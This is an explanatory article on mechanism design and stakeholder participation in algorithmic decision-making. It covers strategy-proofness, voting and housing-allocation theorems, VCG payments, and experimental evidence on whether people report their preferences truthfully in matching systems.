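# Mechanism design as a way to include stakeholders in algorithmic decision-making

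## What is mechanism design, and how does it give stakeholders a role?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that works out rules under which people with private information and their own interests produce a chosen collective result. Examples of such rules include auction formats, voting procedures and systems for assigning pupils to schools. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the theory's central concepts in papers of 1960 and 1972, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) awarded its economics prize to him, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for laying the foundations. Economists have since used the theory to change many institutions. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2024) describes work on school choice, kidney exchange, the US Army's assignment of cadets to branches and the rationing of COVID-19 vaccines. Since about 2016, researchers have also treated mechanism design as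 a way to give the people affected by an algorithm a formal part in its decisions.

An algorithmic decision-making system is a procedure, run wholly or partly by computer, that uses information about people to make decisions affecting them. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) describes decision-making with machine learning as a series of steps. A model makes a prediction (for instance, that an applicant will repay a loan), a decision policy turns the prediction into a decision, and the decision leaves people better or worse off. Some systems make no prediction, such as a computer that determines who lives where by shuffling applicants for public flats into a queue.

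A stakeholder is anyone whose interests such a system affects, whether or not they use or run it. When a housing office allocates flats, the applicants take part, but their children, their future neighbours and the families who fail the eligibility test are also stakeholders.

### The basic model

*Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) sets out the standard model. Each of n participants knows something that the others do not, such as how long a commute she can bear or which flat she likes best. Economists call this information her type and write it θᵢ for participant i. Her type determines how much she values each possible outcome o, written vᵢ(o, θᵢ). If the mechanism charges her pᵢ, her net benefit is vᵢ(o, θᵢ) − pᵢ. Many mechanisms for public services charge nothing or a fixed price, in which case only the value matters.

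Each participant sends a report, mᵢ. The designer decides what form a report can take, such as a ranked list, a number of points, or a yes or no. This format is the preference language, and participants can tell the system only what the format can express. The mechanism is the fixed rule g that turns all the reports into an outcome, g(m₁, …, mₙ) = o.

What remains is the objective, the quantity or standard that the mechanism should maximise or satisfy. A common choice is social welfare, a single measure of how well the group does, here the sum of everyone's values:

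w(o, θ) = v₁(o, θ₁) + … + vₙ(o, θₙ)

Chremos and Malikopoulos also require that participants have reason to report truthfully, that the scheme not need outside money, and that vᵢ − pᵢ not fall below zero for anyone. This last condition, the participation constraint, means that taking part leaves nobody worse off than staying out.

The designer is the person or body that chooses the mechanism and its objective. If she knew every participant's type, she could compute the best outcome and impose it. She usually does not know their types, and the people who do have their own reasons to misreport them. Maskin (2007), in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, calls the theory the "engineering" side of economics because a mechanism designer starts from the result she wants and works back to rules that would produce it, whereas most economists take an existing institution and try to predict its results.

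In Maskin's example, an authority must pick one fuel for two energy users, Alice and Bob. In one state, people care mostly about the present. Alice, who wants convenience, then ranks gas first, followed by oil, coal and nuclear power, while Bob, who wants safety, ranks nuclear first, followed by oil, coal and gas. In the other state, people care about the future. Alice then ranks nuclear first, followed by gas, coal and oil, while Bob ranks oil first, followed by gas, coal and nuclear. The authority wants both of them to get a first or second choice, which means oil in the first state and gas in the second. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority doesn't.

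Simply asking them fails. Alice prefers gas to oil in either state, so she always reports the future-minded one. Bob prefers oil to gas in either state, so he always reports the opposite, and an authority that settles disagreements by tossing a coin gets the right fuel half the time. Maskin's solution drops the question. Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column at the same moment, and the cell gives the fuel:

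| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

When the present matters most, Bob does better with Left whichever row Alice picks, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice can foresee this and picks Top, since she prefers oil to nuclear, and the result is oil. When the future matters most, Alice does better with Bottom whichever column Bob picks, so Bob picks Right, and the result is gas. The authority gets the fuel it wanted in both states, without knowing beforehand which one holds or relying on Alice's or Bob's goodwill. But Alice and Bob had no say in whether "a first or second choice for both" was the right aim.

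Social choice theory addresses the older question of where such an aim should come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the field as the study of how individual inputs such as votes, preferences or judgements combine into collective outputs. In the 18th century, Nicolas de Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can be cyclical. For example, if a third of a group ranks x over y over z, a third y over z over x, and a third z over x over y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings over three or more options meets five conditions that each look reasonable, so whoever chooses a method has to decide which condition to give up.

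For both results, the theorist takes the individual rankings as known. A mechanism designer must first obtain them from people who may gain by misstating them. Chremos and Malikopoulos split the designer's task into preference aggregation and information elicitation. Preference aggregation means finding the best outcome for any given set of types, and information elicitation means getting people to reveal their types. Aggregation is the social choice problem, and mechanism design adds elicitation. Although the two fields start from different points, they overlap, because social choice theorists also study when voters gain by lying.

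### Three tenants and three flats

A housing office has three flats, X, Y and Z, for three tenants. Ana and Ben both prefer X, then Y, then Z. Cem prefers Y, then X, then Z. The office asks each tenant for a ranked list and draws lots to decide the order in which it assigns the flats. The order is Ben, Cem, Ana, so Ben gets X, Cem gets Y, and Ana gets Z, the flat all three like least.

Economists call this procedure random serial dictatorship, because each person in turn chooses freely from whatever remains. In the terms of the model, the tenants' true rankings are their types, the lists are their reports, and the lottery and picking order together are the mechanism. Ana drew a bad place in the lottery, but no exchange would help her without taking a first choice away from Ben or Cem. An allocation is efficient when no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

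Before the draw, six orders are equally likely. Working through all of them gives each tenant's chances:

| | Flat X | Flat Y | Flat Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Cem | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Ana and Ben submitted the same list and face the same odds. *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation* (2020) cites a theorem by the economists Bogomolnaia and Moulin that covers this case. With three people and three objects, random serial dictatorship is the only rule that treats equals equally, always produces an efficient allocation and is strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can do better by misreporting their preferences.

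The theorem does not make the lottery the right rule for every purpose. Suppose the office cared most about giving tenants their first choices. It can do this for at most two tenants, by always giving Y to Cem and tossing a coin between Ana and Ben for X. Four of the six lottery orders already give two tenants their first choice. Replacing the lottery with the coin toss would eliminate Cem's one-in-three risk of getting Z, but raise Ana's and Ben's risk from one in three to one in two. Cem should therefore prefer the coin toss, and Ana and Ben the lottery, but they can't express those preferences by ranking flats.

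Singapore runs a lottery of this kind on a large scale. HDB's *Modes of Sale*, a public guide from the country's Housing and Development Board, explains that applicants for a new flat choose a flat type and a town, and a computer ballot then decides their place in the booking queue and whether they may book. Applying early gives no advantage. The odds are deliberately unequal. First-timer parents and married couples get three ballot chances, other first-timer families two and second-timer families one, and first-timer families who fail repeatedly can get extra chances. The board also sets aside at least 40% of its two-room Flexi flats for seniors. According to *The Price of Quota-based Diversity in Assignment Problems* (2017), applicants may choose only in blocks where their ethnic group has not yet filled its quota. These numbers reflect judgements about who needs a home most or who should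 live beside whom, but applicants cannot give an opinion on them through the ballot.

### How the idea reached algorithm design

In autumn 2016 the computer scientists Rediet Abebe and Kira Goldner began running a research group called Mechanism Design for Social Good. *Mechanism Design for Social Good* (Abebe and Goldner, 2018) set out the group's agenda, which was to use algorithms, optimisation and mechanism design to widen access to opportunity, above all for communities that have had little of it. Mechanism design is relevant because an algorithm's data often come from people with a stake in its output. These people will respond to the rules, and a designer who ignores this will misread what they report.

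Housing is the oldest of their three fields. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way of assigning one house to each person that met their standards of efficiency and fairness but sometimes rewarded people for misreporting their preferences. Random serial dictatorship removes the incentive to misreport but fails their fairness standard. Abebe and Goldner list finding a mechanism that is fair, efficient and safe against misreporting as an open problem. Lin Zhou had already shown in 1990 that no mechanism can satisfy a demanding version of all three, so the practical question is how much of each to give up. In real housing lists, flats and applicants also arrive over time, and an applicant who turns down a poor flat today may get a better one next year. Cities differ on who gets priority and on what removes a person from the list. In services for homeless families, one team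 reassigned places using predictions of how each household would fare, with some reduction in repeat homelessness. Abebe and Goldner also cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's warning that such tools can deepen inequality, and they note that the tools do nothing about the shortage itself.

Mechanism designers who study labour are interested in online platforms that match workers with jobs. A platform decides who can see whom, who may send the first message, and whether a profile shows a photograph or a wage history. Each choice affects the quality of the matches and the amount of discrimination. Platforms can test these choices with experiments, as researchers did when they hid workers' past wages from employers.

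The development cases differ widely in how much they let the people concerned decide. Kudu, a trading service in Uganda, lets farmers and city buyers post prices by text message from basic phones. A project at Makerere University collects photographs of diseased cassava plants through a game that rewards truthful and hard-to-get reports. In these two cases, farmers name prices or supply facts within schemes that others designed. GiveDirectly, a charity, sends donors' money straight to poor households through mobile payment systems. The recipients decide what the aid is for, which comes much closer to setting the objective.

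Abebe and Goldner call for work with "a wide range of stakeholders" in setting objectives, but the partners they name are mostly domain experts in non-governmental organisations, think tanks and companies. Critics have since argued that the approach takes political choices away from the people it is meant to include. The group, now called EAAMO (Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization), has grown to more than 3,000 members in 50 countries. EAAMO's *Call for Participation* for its sixth annual conference, set for November 2026 in Munich, invited work from human-computer interaction and the social sciences as well as economics and computing.

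### One approach among nine

Mechanism design came late to a field that already had traditions of participation. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) identifies nine traditions: user-centred design, service design, participatory design, co-design, action research, value-sensitive design, participatory democracy, deliberation theory, and social choice theory together with mechanism design. It describes the last as the quantitative aggregation of stakeholder preferences, and credits mechanism designers with turning it into a framework for including stakeholders in algorithmic decisions. This description fits social choice theory better than mechanism design, because it leaves out incentives, which are the reason mechanism design is a separate theory.

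Participatory design grew out of workplace labour organising. Its practitioners bring affected people and technologists together in workshops, where non-experts can shape the technology directly and question who holds power over it. According to Delgado and colleagues, advocates of this tradition would object to polling people and adding up the answers because the researchers still decide how stated values become features of a system. Deliberation theorists object that aggregation takes each person's view as it stands. They want people to weigh arguments in small groups and revise their views.

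Suppose that, of the three flats, only X has step-free access, and Ana uses a wheelchair. In a conversation, Ben might learn this and let her have X. A ranked list would show only that they both put X first. But conversation takes time and favours confident speakers, and no city could hold one with tens of thousands of housing applicants. A mechanism can take a report from every applicant and treat equal reports equally.

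### Four roles for a stakeholder

A stakeholder can enter a mechanism at different points, and the word "participation" tends to blur them. In the case of the flats, the tenants could do any of the following:

- report preferences or facts to a fixed mechanism, as they do when they rank X, Y and Z;
- help write its rules, for example by deciding whether families with children draw before everyone else;
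- help set its objective, by choosing between equal treatment in the lottery and the largest number of first choices;
- decide whether the office uses the mechanism at all, or leaves the matter to a caseworker who judges need.

In the standard model, stakeholders have the role of reporting their preferences. *A Control Framework for Socially-Optimal Emerging Mobility Systems* (Malikopoulos, 2023) applies this model to a city's transport. Travellers enter a destination in an app and report their preferred travel time, how many fellow passengers they will tolerate and how much money they think their time is worth. A central computer then recommends a service to each traveller, who may refuse it, and uses tolls, fares and subsidies to keep the whole system near its optimum. The planner defines that optimum, and a traveller who thinks quiet streets matter more than short journeys has no way to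 report that opinion.

The theory does not require such a division of labour. Maskin points out that who the designer is depends on the setting. A government usually chooses how to settle the supply of public goods and a seller chooses the auction format, but a home buyer and a builder negotiate their own contract, so the participants are the designers. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a public example, in which a citizens' committee first agrees on a few "impact fields" for a funding programme, and each member distributes points among them. The fields then become parameters of the algorithm that determines which projects the budget can pay for. The committee therefore helps to write the rule and set its objective in one step, and in practice these two roles will often be hard to separate.

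Other designers leave the choice of objective to stakeholders but do the calculations first. *First-See-Then-Design* proposes computing every decision policy that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another, then letting stakeholders choose among them together. In Sönmez's less direct approach, the designer identifies an institution's mission as its stakeholders understand it, then fixes only the parts of the institution that defeat that mission. This respects the people who know the institution, but by stakeholders he mainly means decision-makers, operators and others involved in its design, and applicants may see its purpose differently.

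Power over whether a system runs at all is the rarest subject. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models an AI agent, a program that acts on its own towards a goal, that receives computing power only while the affected community keeps authorising it. If the community refused, the agent would automatically lose the means to run. The proposal remains theoretical, and it suits only agents that have an identifiable community around them and effects that people can reverse. Existing practice is far from this. Officials and researchers who spoke to Delgado and colleagues for the 2021 survey described public agencies that were legally required to use risk-assessment tools, so stakeholders discussed how the tools would work but never whether to have them.

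Reporting to a fixed mechanism is by far the most studied of the four roles. This is largely because participants in the model choose only what to report, while the designer chooses everything else. Participatory AI in general, of which mechanism design is only a small part, shows a similar pattern. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) coded 80 research papers on projects that used participatory methods. In 68 of the projects, researchers drew out people's preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods, and 57 of those 68 engaged with stakeholders only once. Eight projects involved stakeholders in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and eight took their input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds. None let stakeholders rule out AI, partly because the sample included only projects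 that were about AI from the start.

In a newer count, *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline practitioners to influence decisions, which excluded projects that merely tested a product on users. Even among these projects, stakeholders took part in model training in only 16 and in model development in nine, compared with 85 for problem formulation and 72 for governance. The searches ran mainly through English- and German-language sources, and Mushkani warns against reading the figures as a measure of how common each kind of participation is.

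## Why would people tell the system the truth?

A city that allocates flats or school places by people's preferences can act only on the preferences they report. If some people can do better by lying, the city will act on false preferences, and people who know how to game the rules will gain at the expense of those who don't. Mechanism designers therefore look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. How well they can succeed depends largely on the kind of decision and on whether the rules can include payments.

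### Four guarantees

Strategy-proofness is the strongest of the usual standards. Write f(θ) for the outcome when participants report the types θ, and θ₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except participant i. A mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every participant i, every true type θᵢ, every false report θᵢ′ and every θ₋ᵢ,

vᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − pᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − pᵢ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ)

The left side is her net benefit from honesty and the right side is her net benefit from the lie, both judged by what she really wants. Because the inequality holds whatever the others report, she doesn't have to guess what they will do. Li (2017) points out in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that such rules also make it useless to spy on other participants. This matters most to stakeholders with little time and no inside knowledge. But the guarantee only covers a person lying alone, and a group may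 still gain by lying together.

Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker, requiring only that honesty be best on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others are honest. Suppose a participant believes that honesty beats lying by 1 point in nine cases out of ten and loses by 5 points in the tenth. Honesty is then better on average. But if the bad case actually comes up one time in five, lying is better on average, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the participant's beliefs are.

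The participation constraint ensures that nobody loses by taking part, so how much it helps a stakeholder depends on what would happen if they stayed out. An applicant who ignores a housing ballot keeps her present home, but a district that ignores a vote on where to put a waste plant may still get the plant. Chremos and Malikopoulos set the value of staying out at zero and assume that no outcome has a negative value, which suits sharing benefits better than sharing burdens.

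Weak budget balance requires all the payments together to add up to at least zero, so that taxpayers don't have to subsidise the scheme. The exact form requires a total of exactly zero, which also protects the participants, since no money leaves the group.

### The revelation principle

People can take part in a mechanism without reporting their types. They might bid in an auction, vote over several rounds or pick rows and columns, as in Maskin's fuel example. The revelation principle states that a direct mechanism, in which people report their types, can achieve with honest reports any result that another mechanism achieves in equilibrium. A designer who wants to know which results are achievable therefore needs to consider only direct mechanisms with honest reports.

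The proof is short. Take any mechanism g in which each participant has a message that is best whatever the others send, and write mᵢ(θᵢ) for the best message of type θᵢ. Now build a machine that asks all participants for their types, works out the message each of them would have sent, and feeds these messages into the old mechanism:

f(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(m₁(θ₁), …, mₙ(θₙ))

If a participant reports a false type θᵢ′, the machine sends mᵢ(θᵢ′) for her. She could have sent that message herself under the old rules, and she would have done no better than with mᵢ(θᵢ), the message for her true type. So she gains nothing by lying. The same argument works for Bayesian incentive compatibility if we compare how well the messages serve her on average.

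The principle is most useful for proving that a goal can't be reached. If no honest direct mechanism reaches it, no more elaborate arrangement of rounds and messages will either. But the proof treats the old mechanism and the machine as equivalent, which is true only for people who understand how the machine works and trust it to act for them.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known result of this kind. It concerns rules that use people's rankings to pick one outcome for the whole group, without payments or chance. If at least three outcomes can win and people may rank the outcomes in any order, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite among the outcomes that can win is always chosen.

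In an ordinary vote, people can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Suppose five residents are choosing between a library, a pool and a park. Two prefer the library, two the pool and one the park, and ties go to the library because it was proposed first. The park supporter likes the pool better than the library. If she votes honestly, the library wins, but if she votes for the pool, it wins by three to two. A points system or a run-off would remove this opportunity but create others in different situations.

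The theorem rules out a voting method for three or more options that never rewards a lie and meets even the minimal fairness standard of having no dictator. It does not show that lying often helps. In a large electorate, one vote rarely changes the result, and a voter may not know enough about the others to find a lie that would change it. The theorem also does not cover votes between two options or methods that use chance. With two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help that option. If chance is allowed, a city could draw one voter's ballot at random and follow it. Every voter would then have reason to name her true favourite, though the city might end up with a project disliked by everyone but the voter drawn.

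### Limiting the preferences people can have

One way around the theorem is to find decisions where people's preferences follow a pattern. Suppose a city is writing a formula for nursery places and asks five residents how heavily distance from home should count, on a scale from 0 to 100. They want 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. Each resident likes a result less the further it is from her number, in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

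If the city takes the mean, honest reports give 200 / 5 = 40. The resident who wants 30 can bring the result closer to her preference by reporting 0, which cuts the total to 170 and the mean to 34. The others can exaggerate too, and the reports will settle only when the three residents who want the lowest values report 0 and the two who want the highest report 100. The mean is then 40 again, but the city has learnt almost nothing about what its residents think.

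If the city takes the median, the middle report when all are sorted by size, the result is 30 and nobody gains by lying. The resident at 30 already has what she wants. The residents at 10 and 20 would like a lower result, but any report below 30 leaves the median unchanged, and a report above 30 can only raise it. Likewise, the residents at 40 and 100 would like a higher result, but the only way they can change it is to lower it.

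The median offers this protection because it ignores how far people's answers are from the middle. The resident who wants 100 would have the same influence if she wanted 41. The protection also depends on each person's preferences having a single peak. A parent might think that distance should either decide everything or count for nothing, since a compromise helps neither the families nearby nor those in greatest need. Telling the truth might then no longer be her best choice. If the city sets several weights that compete for the same 100 points, the separate medians may not add up to 100.

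### Charging for influence

Payments offer another way out. Three districts must agree on one site for a new clinic. The first district values site A at 60 and site B at nothing. The other two value site B at 30 and 20, and site A at nothing. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, named after three economists, chooses the site with the highest total reported value, which is A with 60 against 50. It then charges each participant for the loss that her presence causes the others:

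pᵢ = (the others' total value if i had not taken part) − (the others' total value as things are)

Without the first district, site B would have won and the other two would have had a combined benefit of 50. Instead they get nothing, so the first district pays 50 and keeps a net benefit of 10. The other two pay nothing because they did not change the result.

A participant's net benefit is her value for the chosen outcome minus her payment. This equals her own value plus the others' reported value under that outcome, minus an amount that her report can't affect. She therefore wants the outcome with the highest total of her true value plus the others' reported values, and the rule picks that outcome if she is honest. If the district that values B at 30 claimed 45 instead, B would win by 65 to 60, but the district would owe 60 − 20 = 40 for a site worth 30 to it.

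Two districts acting together can do better. If both supporters of site B claim to value it at 61, B wins. Either claim would have been enough on its own, so neither district's presence changes the result, and both pay nothing.

The first district's payment of 50 can't simply go to the other two as compensation, because they would then have a reason to inflate their claims to increase the refund. As Chremos and Malikopoulos note, the rule never runs a deficit but can produce large surpluses. Designers have tried to return part of the surplus without giving people a reason to lie, and Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem*, trained neural networks to find such refund rules. A different mechanism, due to Kenneth Arrow and to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, balances the budget exactly and still picks the efficient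 outcome, but it is only Bayesian incentive compatible.

Public bodies seldom use payment rules of this kind. A valuation in money reflects wealth as well as need, so a rich district's 60 may stand for a mild preference and a poor district's 30 for an urgent one. Many goods are publicly provided because a society has decided that people shouldn't have to outbid each other for them, and the law often forbids selling them. The economist Alvin Roth calls this kind of objection repugnance and, as Li recalls, considers it as real a constraint as technology. Replacing money with points doesn't work either, because people are deterred from exaggerating only if they give up something they could use elsewhere, and points left over after the decision are worthless.

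### Letting people choose in turn

When the decision is about who gets which flat or other private good, people usually care only about what they get themselves. Random serial dictatorship, the lottery from the example of the three flats, relies on this. A tenant can't affect which flats are left when her turn comes, and an honest list gets her the one she likes most among them.

Small changes can destroy this protection. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) points out that many authorities run serial dictatorship but limit the length of the list. Its examples include selective high schools in Chicago, secondary schools in Singapore, high schools in Turkey and Japanese daycare centres. An applicant who may list only three daycare centres could end up with nothing if she lists only popular ones, so she has good reason to leave out a favourite she is unlikely to get. The protection also weakens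 if people care about who gets the other flats, for instance because they want to live near a relative.

### What truthfulness costs

A designer who insists on strategy-proofness has fewer rules to choose from, and sometimes all of them are wasteful. Wang gives the example of households that want to share the cost of a swimming pool. The organiser asks each for an equal share and cancels the project if anyone refuses. Nobody gains by lying, nobody pays more than the pool is worth to them, and the payments cover the cost exactly. But suppose the pool costs 10,000, and nine of the ten households value it at 5,000 each while the tenth values it at 900. The tenth household refuses to pay its 1,000 share, so the organiser cancels a project worth 45,900 to the group.

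Hylland and Zeckhauser's method of assigning houses, which uses no real money, has the same drawback. Everyone gets an equal budget of points to buy chances of getting a house. The mechanism sets a price in points for each house and adjusts the prices until people's chances of getting each house add up to one. A lottery then assigns the houses according to those chances.

Three tenants might all rank flat X first, Y second and Z last. The first two each value X at 100, Y at 10 and Z at 0, while the third values them at 100, 90 and 0. Because their rankings are identical, random serial dictatorship gives each tenant a one-in-three chance of each flat, which is worth about 37 on average to each of the first two and about 63 to the third. Suppose instead that each tenant gets 100 points to spend, and the prices are 200 for X, 100 for Y and nothing for Z. The first two each spend all their points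 on a half chance of X and get Z otherwise, and the third buys Y outright. The expected value is now 50 for each of the first two and 90 for the third, so all three are better off before the draw.

This gain comes from asking people how much they want each flat, which can also give them a reason to lie. The reports determine the prices, so a tenant can sometimes shift prices in her favour by misstating how much she wants a flat. Zhou's impossibility theorem implies that no strategy-proof rule that treats equals equally can always capture the whole gain. With thousands of tenants, each has less reason to lie, because one report hardly moves a price. Abebe and Goldner note that random serial dictatorship has nevertheless become a standard mechanism in many fields, including housing. Its advantage is that people can be honest without thinking about strategy, but they benefit from this only if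 they know it.

### Do people see that honesty is safe?

Strategy-proofness is a property of the rules. As *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) observes, it does not imply that participants recognise, trust or follow the honest strategy. Checking whether people report honestly is difficult because outsiders rarely know what they really want. Researchers have found two good ways to check, both in systems that use deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that holds places provisionally until no further applications are made.

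The first way to find out whether people tell the truth is to question those who have just been through a real match. In the United States, graduating doctors rank hospital training programmes, and the National Resident Matching Program, a clearing house, assigns the posts. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) cites simulations that put an applicant's chance of gaining from a lie at about one in 10,000, and the clearing house advises applicants to rank programmes in their true order. Even so, 17% of the 579 students who answered a survey in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) said that their list did not match their true preferences. Only 5% gave a strategic reason. The rest mentioned reasons such as family or location, or said that they had made a mistake, so the survey alone doesn't settle how many people were trying to game the system.

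Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, removed this ambiguity by fixing the preferences. After the deadline for submitting lists and before the results came out, 1,714 students at 25 medical schools each ranked five imaginary programmes in a simulated match that used the real algorithm. Students received a gift card worth $50 for a place in the best programme, $7.50 for the worst, and $5 for no place at all. Anyone who preferred more money to less should have ranked the programmes by the value of the card, but 399 students (23.3%) did not. Most of them listed all five in the wrong order, and others left some out.

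The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Part of this gap came from test scores, which the researchers had assigned at random and which affected students' chances. Students with low scores both earned less and misreported more. In the second-lowest tenth of scores, 28.6% misreported, compared with 14.0% in the second-highest. People with weak prospects seem either to think they must be cunning or to leave out programmes they don't expect to get.

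Mistrust of the clearing house can't explain much of the dishonest ranking, because 97.3% of the students trusted it to run the algorithm honestly. Rees-Jones and Skowronek also found no support for the idea that people rank a likely programme first to spare themselves disappointment. Reminding a random half of the students which programme they expected to get made no difference. Advice from the clearing house's website did seem to matter. Students who had taken it were about ten percentage points more likely to rank honestly, with other factors held constant, while advice from fellow students had no clear effect. But the advice wasn't assigned at random, so careful students may have been more likely to look for it.

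Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer detected false reports directly in a real match, which assigned applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. They described the work in a working paper, *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, later published as *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*. They could detect false reports because some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships were prestigious and unconditional, and the programmes never saw the lists, so it is hard to think of a reason to prefer the unfunded place.

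In 2014 and 2015, applicants submitted 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of these lists (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left out the funded one. These applicants were well educated, the decision was very important to them, and they had been told in every email and letter from the matching system that a false ranking could only hurt them. The true share of false lists may be higher, since this test detects only one kind of lie. The 137 lists may also include a few from applicants who thought adding another line wasn't worth the trouble, but that can't explain the 73 lists that included both places and ranked the unfunded one higher.

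Applicants who made this error did not always know or admit it. Hassidim and colleagues surveyed 53 of them by telephone after the 2015 match. Only 29 acknowledged the error, and 17 denied it. The most common explanations were that their chances were slim or that they were trying to improve them. Applicants whom no programme would admit were twice as likely as others to have made the error. Many who made it therefore lost nothing, so counting false lists overstates the damage.

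Both studies weaken one of the main arguments for strategy-proof rules, that they put people with and without strategic skill on an equal footing. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that women were eight percentage points more likely than men to misreport, and that students with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be honest. The errors also make the lists less useful as evidence, because an authority that measures demand by counting applicants will underestimate it for schools or programmes that people thought were out of reach.

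### Simpler rules and better explanations

Li's explanation is that honesty can be the best strategy even when people don't see that it is. For example, an object worth $10 to you could be sold in either of two auctions. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. In theory they are equivalent, and in both you should be willing to go up to exactly $10.

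In the sealed auction, a bid of $11 might win the object for $5, while a bid of $10 might lose, so the best result of the wrong bid is better than the worst result of the right one. You have to notice that these two results can't occur at the same price, because if the price were $5, a bid of $10 would also win. In the ascending auction you don't need this step. While the price is below $10, leaving gets you nothing, and the worst that can happen if you stay in until $10 and then leave is that you also get nothing.

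Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where any other strategy departs from it, the worst possible result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy. Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those a person can recognise as safe without reasoning case by case about what others might do.

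He then tested the idea with 144 students at Ohio State University. In one part of the experiment, groups of four divided four cash prizes by serial dictatorship. Some groups submitted ranked lists, which a computer processed in order of priority. In others, the players took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Both versions implement the same rule, and the list version is the direct mechanism that a designer following the revelation principle would choose. Yet 36% of the games with lists ended differently than they would have under correct play, compared with 7% of the games with turns. When Li repeated the comparison with 404 new participants, who played once for prizes twelve times as large, the figures were 40% and 8%. The most common mistake with lists was to rank the second-best prize first.

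Taking turns also helps people who doubt the organiser. Li showed that a rule has an obviously strategy-proof version exactly when the organiser can carry it out using only promises that each participant can check for herself. A tenant who picks a flat from those still available can see that she got what she chose, while one who hands in a list has to trust the computer. Applicants in Singapore's flat sales pick their flats in queue order at the booking stage, but their earlier choice of town is still a gamble on how many others want the same one.

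Not every good rule can take this form. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that deferred acceptance, in general, has no obviously strategy-proof version, and Li proved the same for a well-known procedure in which people trade places in cycles. Taking turns is also slow, because each person must wait for everyone ahead of her. Li's test also misses some kinds of difficulty, such as confusing labels on a form.

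When the rule has to stay complicated, the organiser can try to explain it better. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) proposes describing a mechanism to one person at a time. The other people's reports determine a menu of places you could get, and you receive the one you ranked highest. Your own list can't change the menu, so an honest list gets you the best place on it. Deferred acceptance is usually described as a series of proposals and rejections, which makes this much harder to prove.

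In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested five descriptions on 542 people, who then played ten rounds for money and took a test on whether honesty was safe. About three quarters of those who received the traditional description could work out a result by themselves at the first attempt. But that group as a whole scored only 56% on the test, hardly more than the 54% scored by people who had learnt almost nothing about the rules. People who received a short version of the menu description, which left out how the menu was produced, scored 71%.

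Behaviour changed less. People ranked the prizes honestly in 59% of rounds after the short menu description and in 48% after the nearly empty one, and overall patterns of behaviour did not differ clearly between the five groups. Test scores predicted honesty much better than the descriptions did. Among people who scored below roughly 75%, about half the rankings were honest whatever the score, while above that level most people were honest in 80 to 100% of rounds. An explanation therefore has to make people understand fully, because a small improvement in understanding does little to increase honesty.

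Gonczarowski and colleagues deliberately gave no advice on how to rank. Authorities can tell people to be honest, but people also get advice from others. In New South Wales, most university applicants go through a central clearing house. *A field evaluation of a matching mechanism* (Guillen, Kesten and colleagues, 2022) found that these applicants also hear from individual universities and that the advice is often confusing and misleading.

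Parents, who make these decisions for their children, do no better than students. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, had 324 parents and 216 students compete for places at seven imaginary schools, with £55 for a place at their favourite. Under deferred acceptance, only 26% of the parents and 22% of the students ranked the schools honestly, although 88% of all participants had passed a quiz on the rules. Most earlier experiments found much higher rates. Their results range from 16% to over 90% depending on the set-up, so no single figure describes how honest people are. Unlike the American medical students, participants with higher reasoning scores were less honest. One possible reason is that the medical students had had months of advice, while the parents had only just learned the rules and the clever ones looked for something to exploit.

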